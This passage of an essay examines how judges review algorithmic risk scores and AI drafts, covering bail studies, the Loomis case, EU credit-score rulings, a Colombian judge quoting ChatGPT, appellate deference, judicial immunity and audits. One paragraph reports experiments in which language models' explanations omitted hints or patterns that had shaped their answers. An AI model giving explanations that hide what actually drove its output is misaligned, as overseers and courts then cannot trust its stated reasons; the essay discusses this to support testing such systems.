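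The comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit misconduct. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those would have committed misconduct, the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. If she had agreed with the algorithm about who was risky and had only been more lenient, the two figures would match.

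This judge jailed some of the 80 people the algorithm would release, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if freed. The researchers estimated this from defendants with similar scores who came before other judges, since cases were assigned almost at random. They extended the pattern from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would happen if everyone below a given score went free. The results depend on that extrapolation, though several other ways of doing it gave similar results.

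On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining tenth did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the records. They had similar politics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After a different defendant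 was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

This is a serious problem for the argument that judges should review recommendations because they can see things a program can't. Most of these judges had extra information, and it made their predictions worse. But the top tenth show that the information had some value.

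### The Dane County trial

The best-designed test of a risk score in use is a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money to go free, and a signature bond, which requires only a signature. The judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation in a randomly selected set of cases, and neither in the others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

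| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA would recommend cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation lowered the rate at which judges disagreed with it from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent of cases. The PSA therefore changed some decisions, but it left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged.

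The researchers couldn't directly measure whether decisions improved, because they never observed how some defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose the groups with and without the PSA each have 1,000 defendants, N of whom would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both groups. Without the PSA, the judge gives 750 people signature bonds, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. Another N − 600 people get cash bail needlessly, so the total number of errors is 150 + (N − 600), or N − 450. With the PSA, 740 people get signature bonds, of whom 600 behave well and 140 don't, so the total is N − 460, which is ten fewer errors whatever N is.

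In the real data, the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. For missed hearings and new violent offences, following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide, with or without the PSA, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on too many people who didn't need it. A language model available in 2024 also did worse than the judge, though that result is now dated.

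This finding and the study of the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges, can both be right because they treated harshness differently. Dane County's recommendation came from a formula that was much harsher than its judge, and the trial counted that harshness as error. Angelova and colleagues removed any such difference by comparing decisions at the same release rate. A judge might be worse than a program at ranking defendants by risk and still make fewer mistakes if the program's cut-off is in the wrong place.

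### What happened in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

The law also made it possible to test what a recommendation adds to a score. *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the economic research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, explains that Kentucky judges already saw scores before June 2011. From then on they also received a recommendation of lenient bail, but only for defendants below a cut-off. The economist Alex Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.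 If judges had previously been lenient with 50 in 100 such defendants, they would now be lenient with 65 to 70. Camner McKay points out in *Who decides?* (2025) that the predictions had not changed, so the judges were not reacting to new information about risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, who could say they had followed official advice if a released defendant committed a crime. In a separate paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants at moderate risk, so the two groups could be treated differently even when the recommendation was the same.

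Virginia used a risk score at sentencing, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2022), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores but often departed from them, and that neither imprisonment nor reoffending detectably fell. Many of the departures favoured young defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. These overrides are mistakes if the only aim is to prevent new crimes, but if a nineteen-year-old deserves less blame, they are a reason to keep judicial discretion.

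These studies all concern risk scores, and their most recent data are several years old. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review found at most modest effects on judges' decisions, which suggests that little has changed. A language model's draft may influence a judge more than a score does, because it includes reasons she can adopt. Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* reports that Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division of the English High Court, shares Karin Schwartz's worry that persuasive AI text narrows a judge's own thinking.

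### Reviewers who never override

Bad overrides at least leave a trace. A reviewer who approves everything changes nothing, but the file says that a human checked the decision.

American immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people facing deportation, until June 2017, when it stopped recommending release. If the tool had previously recommended release for 20 people in every 100, and officers had agreed on the merits, they should have overridden its detention recommendation for about 20 in every 100 after the change. But *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers became only slightly more likely to override the tool, even though it now recommended detention much more often. Supervisors offset part of that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

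Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because it is usually right, may be one reason officers followed the new recommendations. It is probably not the only one, since they may also have taken the recommendations as an instruction from above, with much the same result for people in detention.

Reviewers also follow recommendations to protect themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges in competitive elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance seems to have done little for public safety.

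Workload is another problem. Sir Geoffrey Vos, until recently the head of civil justice in England and Wales, warned in August 2026 that a judge who has to deal with 1,000 decisions will end up approving whatever the machine recommends, because of "economic and time pressures", according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026). At five minutes each, 1,000 decisions would take more than 80 hours. If the program is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the judge would have to find 50 errors without knowing which files contain them.

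People can review a machine's recommendation better when they have their own source of information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-welfare tool to show some staff the wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They also had the details of the allegation. A manager who checks a productivity score against the log that produced it has no separate source of information.

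### Who benefits from a weak safeguard

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that weak review is harmful because it makes flawed systems easier to adopt. He examined policies that require a human to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Yet an agency that could never have defended fully automatic detention can defend detention by an officer who consults a tool, and public debate shifts from whether the tool is good enough to whether someone looked at its output. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that it is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed.

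A poor check can be worse than none for average accuracy, as the formula shows, so a better reply to Green is about rare disasters. A reviewer who adds a few small errors might still be worth having if she reliably stops the program from jailing the wrong man. But a government that relies on this argument ought to test whether she does, and the evidence from the immigration officers is not encouraging.

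The reviewer may also end up taking the blame when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the person protects the system and its makers. One of her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic when ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots, who were used to the automation doing most of the flying, lost control. Much of the public discussion was about their errors. A judge who has two weeks to approve 1,000 recommendations is in a similar position, since she signs every one.

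Albright's account of Kentucky seems to suggest the opposite, because the recommendation shielded the judge there. Which of the two happens probably depends on who is looking for someone to blame. If a released defendant commits a murder, the press may accept that the judge followed official guidance. If the tool proves defective, the agency that bought it can say that a judge was responsible for every decision. In both cases, the judge can defend following the recommendation more easily than wrongly overriding it, so she has little reason to risk an override.

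Elish's idea of a crumple zone fits best where the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to do the job for which she is later held responsible. It does not cover everyone who is blamed for unchecked work. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) describes *Lnu v. Blanche*, in which a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers for six months over briefs that cited nonexistent cases. Law graduates had prepared the arguments, and the lawyers admitted that they did not ordinarily verify the citations, though they could easily have looked the cases up.

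### Lord Sales on the loss of skill

Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, took up several of these problems in a speech to a lawyers' conference in November 2026. He expects AI-assisted claimants to flood the courts with cases, and thinks the courts may need AI to cope. He would consider automated decisions in areas such as low-value civil disputes, especially if both parties agree. According to Hilborne's *Sales* (2026), he noted that European human rights law already lets people waive parts of their right to a fair trial if they do so freely and know what they are giving up.

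He also suggested that AI could make the first decision in fields such as planning and welfare, with review by a human court. European case law already accepts a similar arrangement, in which specialist officials decide and a court supervises them. He thought serious criminal cases were "plainly a very different matter".

Yet he doubted that human review would stay effective. He warned that as a program becomes more reliable, reviewers will be more tempted to accept its answers, until they approve them without checking. He worried even more that reviewers would lose their own skills. Lawyers learn judgment by reading dozens of cases and having their drafts criticized in detail. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) reports his warning that, if software does that work, people will gradually lose the ability to tell when its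 answers are wrong. The same could happen to judges who stop researching and writing.

In the formula, this lowers c. Suppose a program is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a judge catches 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct outputs. She reduces errors only from 50 per 1,000 to 49. If years of approving drafts reduce her catch rate to 10 per cent, errors rise to 64 per 1,000. The court would see no change in the program's error rate or in its own procedures.

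There is no direct evidence yet that judges are losing skill in this way. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Working without AI, the doctors found a growth in about 28 per cent of examinations before it was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, and finding a growth on a screen is a different skill from weighing a dismissal, but the change took only months.

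Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks think the loss could begin before a judge weighs the facts. Their work, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026), concerns judicial perception, a judge's capacity to notice the important facts of a case and see why they matter. Even a judge with excellent judgment who starts from a summary may never wonder about the promise that persuaded the dismissed worker to leave her old job, and so may never weigh it.

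Lord Sales's remedy is to train some lawyers and judges without AI, so that a smaller group of experts can supervise the machines. He accepts that this would cost more per person. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Vos's warning, because fewer supervisors would each have more decisions to check. A small group could review difficult cases well, but it could not read every low-value claim properly.

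### Changing how review works

The change with the clearest case is to have the judge record her own view before she sees the recommendation. San Francisco's prosecutors did something like this when they entered a provisional decision before reading the full file. If a bail judge did the same, the court would have her first view, the program's output and her final decision, and could see in each case whether the program had changed her mind. At present, measuring the program's influence takes a randomised trial like Dane County's, which shows only the average effect.

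Recording a first view may also reduce automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice about nutrition, including making them decide first. The volunteers, who were not judges, followed wrong advice less often than when the AI gave its answer with an explanation, though they liked these designs less. In September 2026, Judge Arun Subramanian similarly suggested to law firms that lawyers write a first draft without AI, but this was advice on training young lawyers and was not based on an experiment.

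A judge's first view shouldn't bind her, because in the mid-Atlantic city most judges made matters worse when they overrode the algorithm. Telling each judge how her past overrides turned out would be more useful. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on useful facts that the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail. They also raise the possibility of constraining the least skilled judges. Constraining an independent judge would be delicate, and courts would need many cases to tell poor skill from bad luck.

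Courts can also choose whether to show the judge an official recommendation along with the score. Kentucky's experience suggests that judges are freer when they see only the score. A legislature has a reason to include the recommendation if it wants more releases, and to leave it out if it wants an independent second opinion.

Finally, review could concentrate on the cases where the program is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the program that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases can flag 100 uncertain ones, and 30 of the errors are among them. The judge from the first example, who catches 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of correct outputs, reviews only those. She misses 18 of the 30 errors and adds 3.5 new ones, and the 20 errors in the other 900 cases remain. The total is 41.5, compared with 77.5 if she reviews everything and 50 if she reviews nothing. She would also have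 ten times as long for each file. The calculation fails if the program assigns high confidence to wrong outputs in unusual cases, so the court would still need to send her some unflagged files at random. People whose files she did not review would get no human decision unless they appealed.

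## Reasons, appeals and liability when software decides

People whose cases no judge reviewed can still appeal, but an appeal is of little use to someone who can't find out what went wrong. Suppose a court uses the straight-line notice formula, and a clerk enters eight years' service for a dismissed worker instead of eighteen. The worker is awarded about nine and a half months' notice instead of more than fourteen. To contest this, she needs to know that software produced the figure and which facts it used. She also needs reasons her lawyer can follow, since a program can give correct facts an absurd weight, and a court that can change the award. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, treats this ability to contest a ruling as part of the basis of judicial authority, and doubts that automation can provide it.

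Notice that AI was used should be the easiest of these to give, yet even appeal judges sometimes lack it. A federal appeals court criticised a trial judge's use of AI in February 2026 after he said in an interview that he had used it in a Texas election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the appeal judges wrote that it was "uncertain" whether he meant the case in front of them. The parties probably couldn't tell whether he had used AI in their case either.

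A party who notices a problem late may lose the right to object to it. ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases* describes a California dispute over a dog called Kyra, in which one side's lawyer cited two cases that did not exist. The court told the losing side to draft the order, and then approved a draft that repeated the fake cases. In March 2026 an appeals court agreed that this was an error but let the order stand, because the losing side had supplied the text and objected much too late. A month earlier, Mixon (2026), in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, had argued that appeals courts should automatically reverse decisions that rest on invented authority, even if it did not change the result. That would help some people, but someone would still have to notice that the authority was invented.

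### Eric Loomis and the secret score

The best-known American ruling on a secret method is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with bar charts that rated Loomis a high risk on all three COMPAS scales, which cover pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report also said that nobody should use the scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or for how long.

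The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and the risk score. The two sentences totaled six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and argued that the score had denied him due process in three ways. He couldn't check its accuracy, because the company treated the weights as a trade secret. It was based on the behaviour of a group, when he had a right to an individual sentence. And it took his sex into account.

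He based his secrecy argument on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin court thought his case was different because he and the judge had the same COMPAS report. He could check its list of 21 questions and answers, which recorded, for example, twelve earlier arrests, and argue that other facts made the score wrong.

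Loomis could check the inputs to his COMPAS score but not how they were weighted. The defence's expert testified that sentencing courts didn't know whether COMPAS compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court rejected the other two arguments more easily. A judge who considers a group-based score along with facts about the defendant is still passing an individual sentence, it held. It also thought that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on it. (He had not brought an equal-protection claim, which might have been harder to answer.)

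All the justices who sat voted to uphold the sentence, but they limited how judges may use COMPAS in future. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely outside prison, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

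- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
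- The tool's purpose was to help the Department of Corrections with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

The warnings give a judge reasons to distrust the score but no way to correct it. If a Black defendant scores eight out of ten, the third warning doesn't help the judge work out whether he should have scored eight, seven or five. The limits on using the score are also awkward, because a judge may consider it in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community but not in deciding whether to imprison him, and for many defendants those are the same question.

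In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, was more troubled. She said the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, and that the lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how the tool worked. The court had nevertheless refused to let the company file a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, as ABA Journal notes.

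### European rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has been less willing to accept secrecy, although its main cases concern credit rather than courts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision.

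The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by National Law Review. Otherwise the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked, SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything, and the customer would get no explanation from either. It left a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the ruling was the court's first interpretation of the European limit on fully automated decisions.

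The same reasoning does not apply directly to sentencing, because a separate EU directive covers criminal justice. If it did, a judge's signature would not be enough to make a score merely advisory.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what a customer is entitled to be told about an automated credit check. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after such a check, even though her score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). An Austrian court found that the credit agency had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the agency had to do to comply.

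According to the passage quoted by datenschutz notizen, the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she can understand. The CJEU added that a complex formula would not be enough, and suggested that showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might help. For the dismissed worker, such an explanation could be a single sentence that lets her see the clerk's mistake at once: the program counted eight years' service and awarded 9.4 months, and each further year would have added half a month.

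A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). In Wisconsin, the company kept its method secret, and the judge received a warning about it. The European approach at least lets someone who can demand answers see the method, although that official may not be able to tell whether a weight is wrong.

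### The Colombian judge who quoted ChatGPT

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ordered a health insurer to waive treatment fees for an autistic child whose family couldn't afford them, and to cover his transport. The judge had asked ChatGPT legal questions and included the questions and answers in his ruling. He wrote that he did this to add to his reasons and save drafting time, not to replace the judge's decision, according to *用人工智能判决案件* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. ChatGPT's answers matched the conclusion he had drawn from an earlier Constitutional Court ruling. A professor at the University of Rosario called the practice irresponsible because ChatGPT tends to give inaccurate answers.

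The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of August 2024 and found no breach of due process, because the judge had consulted ChatGPT after reaching and justifying his decision, so the software had not replaced him. It also held that AI may not substitute for a judge's own reasoning, and that judges who use it must say so, check its output and protect personal data. It ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council did that December.

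The insurer in Cartagena knew more than Loomis did. It could read exactly what the judge had typed and the output he received, but only because he chose to print them. T-323 made such disclosure mandatory, but it did not give the parties a way to discover use that a judge does not disclose.

### Whether the written reason decided the case

The finding that the Colombian judge decided first and asked ChatGPT afterwards matters a great deal, but it is hard to verify from a ruling. A judge who asked the chatbot first, liked its answer and then looked for a precedent could have written much the same text. Showing that a written reason led to the decision requires separate evidence.

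*Loomis* has the same weakness. At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. At a later hearing, after Loomis had challenged the score, the judge said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge may well have been right, since his other reasons were substantial. But he was judging what he would have done without seeing the COMPAS charts, and people are not good at knowing what influenced them. In Wisconsin, a defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and the main evidence is usually what the judge chose to say.

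A ruling's text occasionally shows where it came from, though most influences on a judge leave no such trace. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked for an order protecting her son from his father. The trial judge refused it in a ruling that repeated part of the father's brief almost word for word, including a nonexistent case and a missing space after a section symbol. The appellate opinion doesn't mention AI, and someone could have copied the text by hand.

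A court can test a model's stated reasons by changing one fact and running the model again, which nobody can do with a person. Suppose a model's draft awards a worker twelve months and gives her age, 56, as an important reason. The court can change her age to 36, leave everything else the same and rerun the model, several times if its answers vary. If the award stays at twelve months, her age had no visible effect on it. If the award falls to nine, her age did have an effect, though perhaps not for the reason the draft gives.

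Experiments on language models suggest that courts should test whether the reasons software gives match what influenced its decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions arranged so that the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. All these models have since been replaced, and newer ones may do better, but courts shouldn't assume that they do.

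Rerunning the model tests only the draft, not how much it influenced the judge who edited it. To determine that, the court would need a record of what she thought before she read the draft.

### What earns deference on appeal

How closely an appeal court examines a ruling depends on the standard of review. American appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, which is called de novo review. They defer more to findings of fact, and still more to discretionary choices, which they overturn only for an abuse of discretion. If anything from twelve to eighteen months' notice would be reasonable and the trial judge awards twelve, the award stands even if every appeal judge would have chosen fifteen.

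Roggensack's opinion in *Loomis* repeats the usual justification for this deference, that the trial judge is "best suited" to consider the relevant factors and the defendant's demeanour. Deference is also practical, because appeals would never end if every award were open to a second opinion. But Wisconsin's appeal courts will not defer to a sentence that lacks "an explained judicial reasoning process".

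In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, asks why anyone would defer to a bot and makes a case for de novo review of everything AI has shaped, including findings of fact and rulings on evidence. He admits that this would mean more work for appeal courts and might slow them down. Part of his concern is that a trial judge's mistake matters more than a lawyer's, because "when judges do it, it becomes the law", as he told ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*.

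His argument is strong where the software only read documents. Appeal judges can read the same documents, so the trial court had no advantage that would justify deference. His argument is weaker where the judge watched the worker give evidence, decided that she was telling the truth and used a model only to put the dates in order. It seems sensible to defer to a judge on what she can show she weighed herself. But this rule would give her a reason not to disclose that she used the software, since doing so would expose her ruling to closer review. A court that adopted the rule would therefore have to keep its own records of when judges used a model.

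A program that measures something, such as the distance from a wall to a boundary, could earn deference on its own record, because testers can compare its results with known answers. Courts could trust it as they trust a laboratory instrument, and the other side could still challenge the result. When a program decides how much notice a worker is due, its developer can show at most that it agrees with past judges. An appeal court that deferred to the program for that reason would be deferring to judges who never met the worker in the case.

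*Contreras* suggests how existing law might treat a judge who signs a draft without thinking about it. The mother's lawyer had warned the trial judge that the case in the father's brief was fictitious. The brief also misread the statute. Any one of the four kinds of abuse it lists is enough, but the ruling treated fear of imminent injury as a requirement. The appeal judges wrote that relying on fake cases is "fundamentally incompatible with an informed exercise of discretion". The same result might have been possible on proper legal grounds, as an earlier decision they followed makes clear, but they reversed the ruling and sent the case to a different judge.

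A result within the permitted range isn't enough if the judge did not use her discretion properly to reach it. A lawyer could make the same argument about a draft the judge did not read. That would be harder to prove than a fake case, which anyone with a legal database can look up, because a draft that gives too little weight to eighteen years' service looks like an ordinary judgment.

### One model and no conflicting rulings

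Appeal courts also depend on trial judges to disagree. One judge may give extra notice to workers whom an employer lured from a secure job, while another refuses it. A losing worker can then cite the favourable ruling, and the conflict gives a higher court reason to settle the question. The US Supreme Court often takes a case because lower courts have disagreed.

In this invented example, ten judges each hear 20 cases a year about workers who were lured away, or 200 in all. The law requires extra notice for these workers, and each judge has an independent 30 per cent chance of misreading it. A judge who misreads it does so in all 20 cases. The province then gives all ten judges a single model, which also has a 30 per cent chance of misreading the law, and they adopt its answers.

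| | Ten judges deciding separately | One model for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong awards | 60 | 60 |
| Chance that all 200 awards are wrong | Below 0.001% | 30% |
| Chance that some rulings conflict | About 97% | None |

All ten judges agree only if they are all right or all wrong, and the chance of that is 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. The model makes no more errors on average, but its errors occur together. A worker who suspects that her award is too low will find 199 similar rulings, which look like settled law, and her lawyer may well advise her not to appeal.

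Real judges are less independent than this. They read the same textbooks and follow the same precedents, so they can all make the same mistake too. A shared model's mistake may also be easier to correct, because one successful appeal would expose it in all 200 cases and the developer could fix it once, but only if somebody brings that appeal.

The appeal is then less likely to succeed if the higher court uses the same model. Suppose each court would go wrong in a share e of cases, and let r be the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. The share of cases that both courts get wrong is:

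e² + r × e(1 − e)

If the trial and appeal courts each have an error rate of 10 per cent, the trial court makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If everyone appeals, 10 of those mistakes remain after appeal when the two courts' errors are independent, 55 when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and all 100 when it is 1. Using a different company's model for the appeal court might not bring the correlation close to zero, since models from different developers gave similar sentences in the pilot study that compared them with real courts.

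The province could restore some of the lost disagreement by having judges decide a random 20 of the 200 cases without the software. If the model had applied the law incorrectly, about 14 of those awards should conflict with its answers, compared with about 6 if it had applied the law correctly. The higher court would still have to decide which interpretation was correct.

### Suing the judge

A party who believes that a judge let a machine decide the case might want compensation as well as a new ruling. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada judge who had ruled against him in family proceedings. Yona's *No Can Sue* reports that she had dismissed five of his motions as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there, but not all in capital letters, and took this as proof that AI alone had read his papers.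 This is weak evidence, because a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake.

American judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial acts, even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. The immunity does not cover nonjudicial acts or acts "in the clear absence of all jurisdiction". Phillips tried to use both exceptions. He argued that a judge who delegates the entire decision has not performed a judicial act and has no jurisdiction to do what she did.

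Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* on 12 August 2026. Her reasoning, quoted by Berman (2026) in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, was based on the kind of act Parlade had performed, not how Parlade had performed it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, this ruling concerned a case before Parlade, and Phillips did not allege that anything had happened outside Parlade's chambers. He also cited no authority for his claim about jurisdiction.

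Judges had immunity from lawsuits before they used AI. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court gave immunity to a judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter without holding a hearing or notifying the girl. Defenders of the doctrine usually argue that judges would decide less honestly if they feared being sued by every losing party, and that losing parties should appeal instead.

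Navarro did not decide whether a judge may lawfully or ethically delegate a ruling, or whether Parlade had used AI. Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports that allegation. Navarro also left aside the *Rooker–Feldman* doctrine, which generally stops people who lose in state courts from asking lower federal courts to undo the judgment. Phillips was not a good litigant to test the question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) counted this as at least his tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with state courts, and none of the earlier ones had succeeded. Other federal judges are free to disagree, since one trial court's ruling doesn't bind them.

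Immunity protects Parlade from paying damages, but it doesn't protect her ruling on appeal. A state appeal court could accept that issuing the ruling was a judicial act and still refuse to defer to it if the evidence showed that no judge had weighed the case.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, Volokh, who found the decision, says a litigant can still appeal in the state courts, seek other legal relief or file a disciplinary complaint. An appeal can replace the ruling, but the appeal judges may never need to find out who or what wrote it. A disciplinary body could ask the judge directly, but the answer wouldn't by itself change the result of the case.

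## Audits, regulators and public inquiries

An appeal examines one ruling, so it would probably miss a fault that shortens the notice period of every worker over fifty by half a month. Finding it requires an audit, a structured examination of a decision system by someone other than its operator.

### What an auditor can test

| Test | A question it could answer | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
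| Accuracy | Do about 30 per cent of defendants with a 30 per cent score miss court? | Each defendant's score and what he did later |
| Differences between groups | Does the program wrongly label one race high risk more often? | The same records, plus each person's race |
| Stability | Does the award change if only the worker's name changes? | A way to run the program with the court's own instructions |
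| Overrides | Which recommendations do judges reject, and are they right to? | Every recommendation, the decision that followed and, where there is one, the later outcome |

An accuracy test needs many cases. If the true rate of missed hearings is p and the auditor has n defendants, chance will usually move the rate she observes by up to about 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 defendants and a true rate of 30 per cent, she could easily see anything from 24 to 36 per cent. A small county can't tell a good score from one that is off by five percentage points unless it pools its records with other counties. With 2,000 defendants, the range narrows to 28 to 32 per cent. A notice award has no later outcome to check, so the auditor can only compare it with the awards of judges who haven't seen the program's answer.

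Testing for differences between groups splits the sample, which makes the numbers smaller still. The auditor also needs data that the court may not hold, and has to choose a measure of fairness, since Chouldechova's equation shows that a tool often can't satisfy every measure at once. European law restricts the use of information about race or health, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now lets a wider range of developers and users process it, exceptionally and under safeguards, to detect and correct bias.

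A stability test needs a baseline, because a language model can answer the same question differently twice. Suppose the auditor reruns 200 unchanged files and the award changes in 8 of them. She then reruns them with only the worker's name changed, and the award changes in 22. The name probably accounts for about 14 of those changes. The developer doesn't have to reveal any weights for this test, so a trade secret like the one in *Loomis* wouldn't prevent it. But the auditor has to test the version the court uses, with the same settings.

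An auditor needs override records for each judge, because the court's overall rate can conceal large differences between them. If judges reject 5 per cent of recommendations, one sceptical judge may account for most of the rejections while her colleagues approve almost everything. The court, not the developer, usually holds these records. The auditor could also plant errors in copies of closed files and count how many the reviewers catch.

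A program could do well on all of these tests and still apply an unlawful rule, so someone also has to compare its formula with the statute. If a formula breaks the law in the same way for everyone, its results will be stable, and staff who follow it will have nothing to override.

### Which court software is high-risk in Europe

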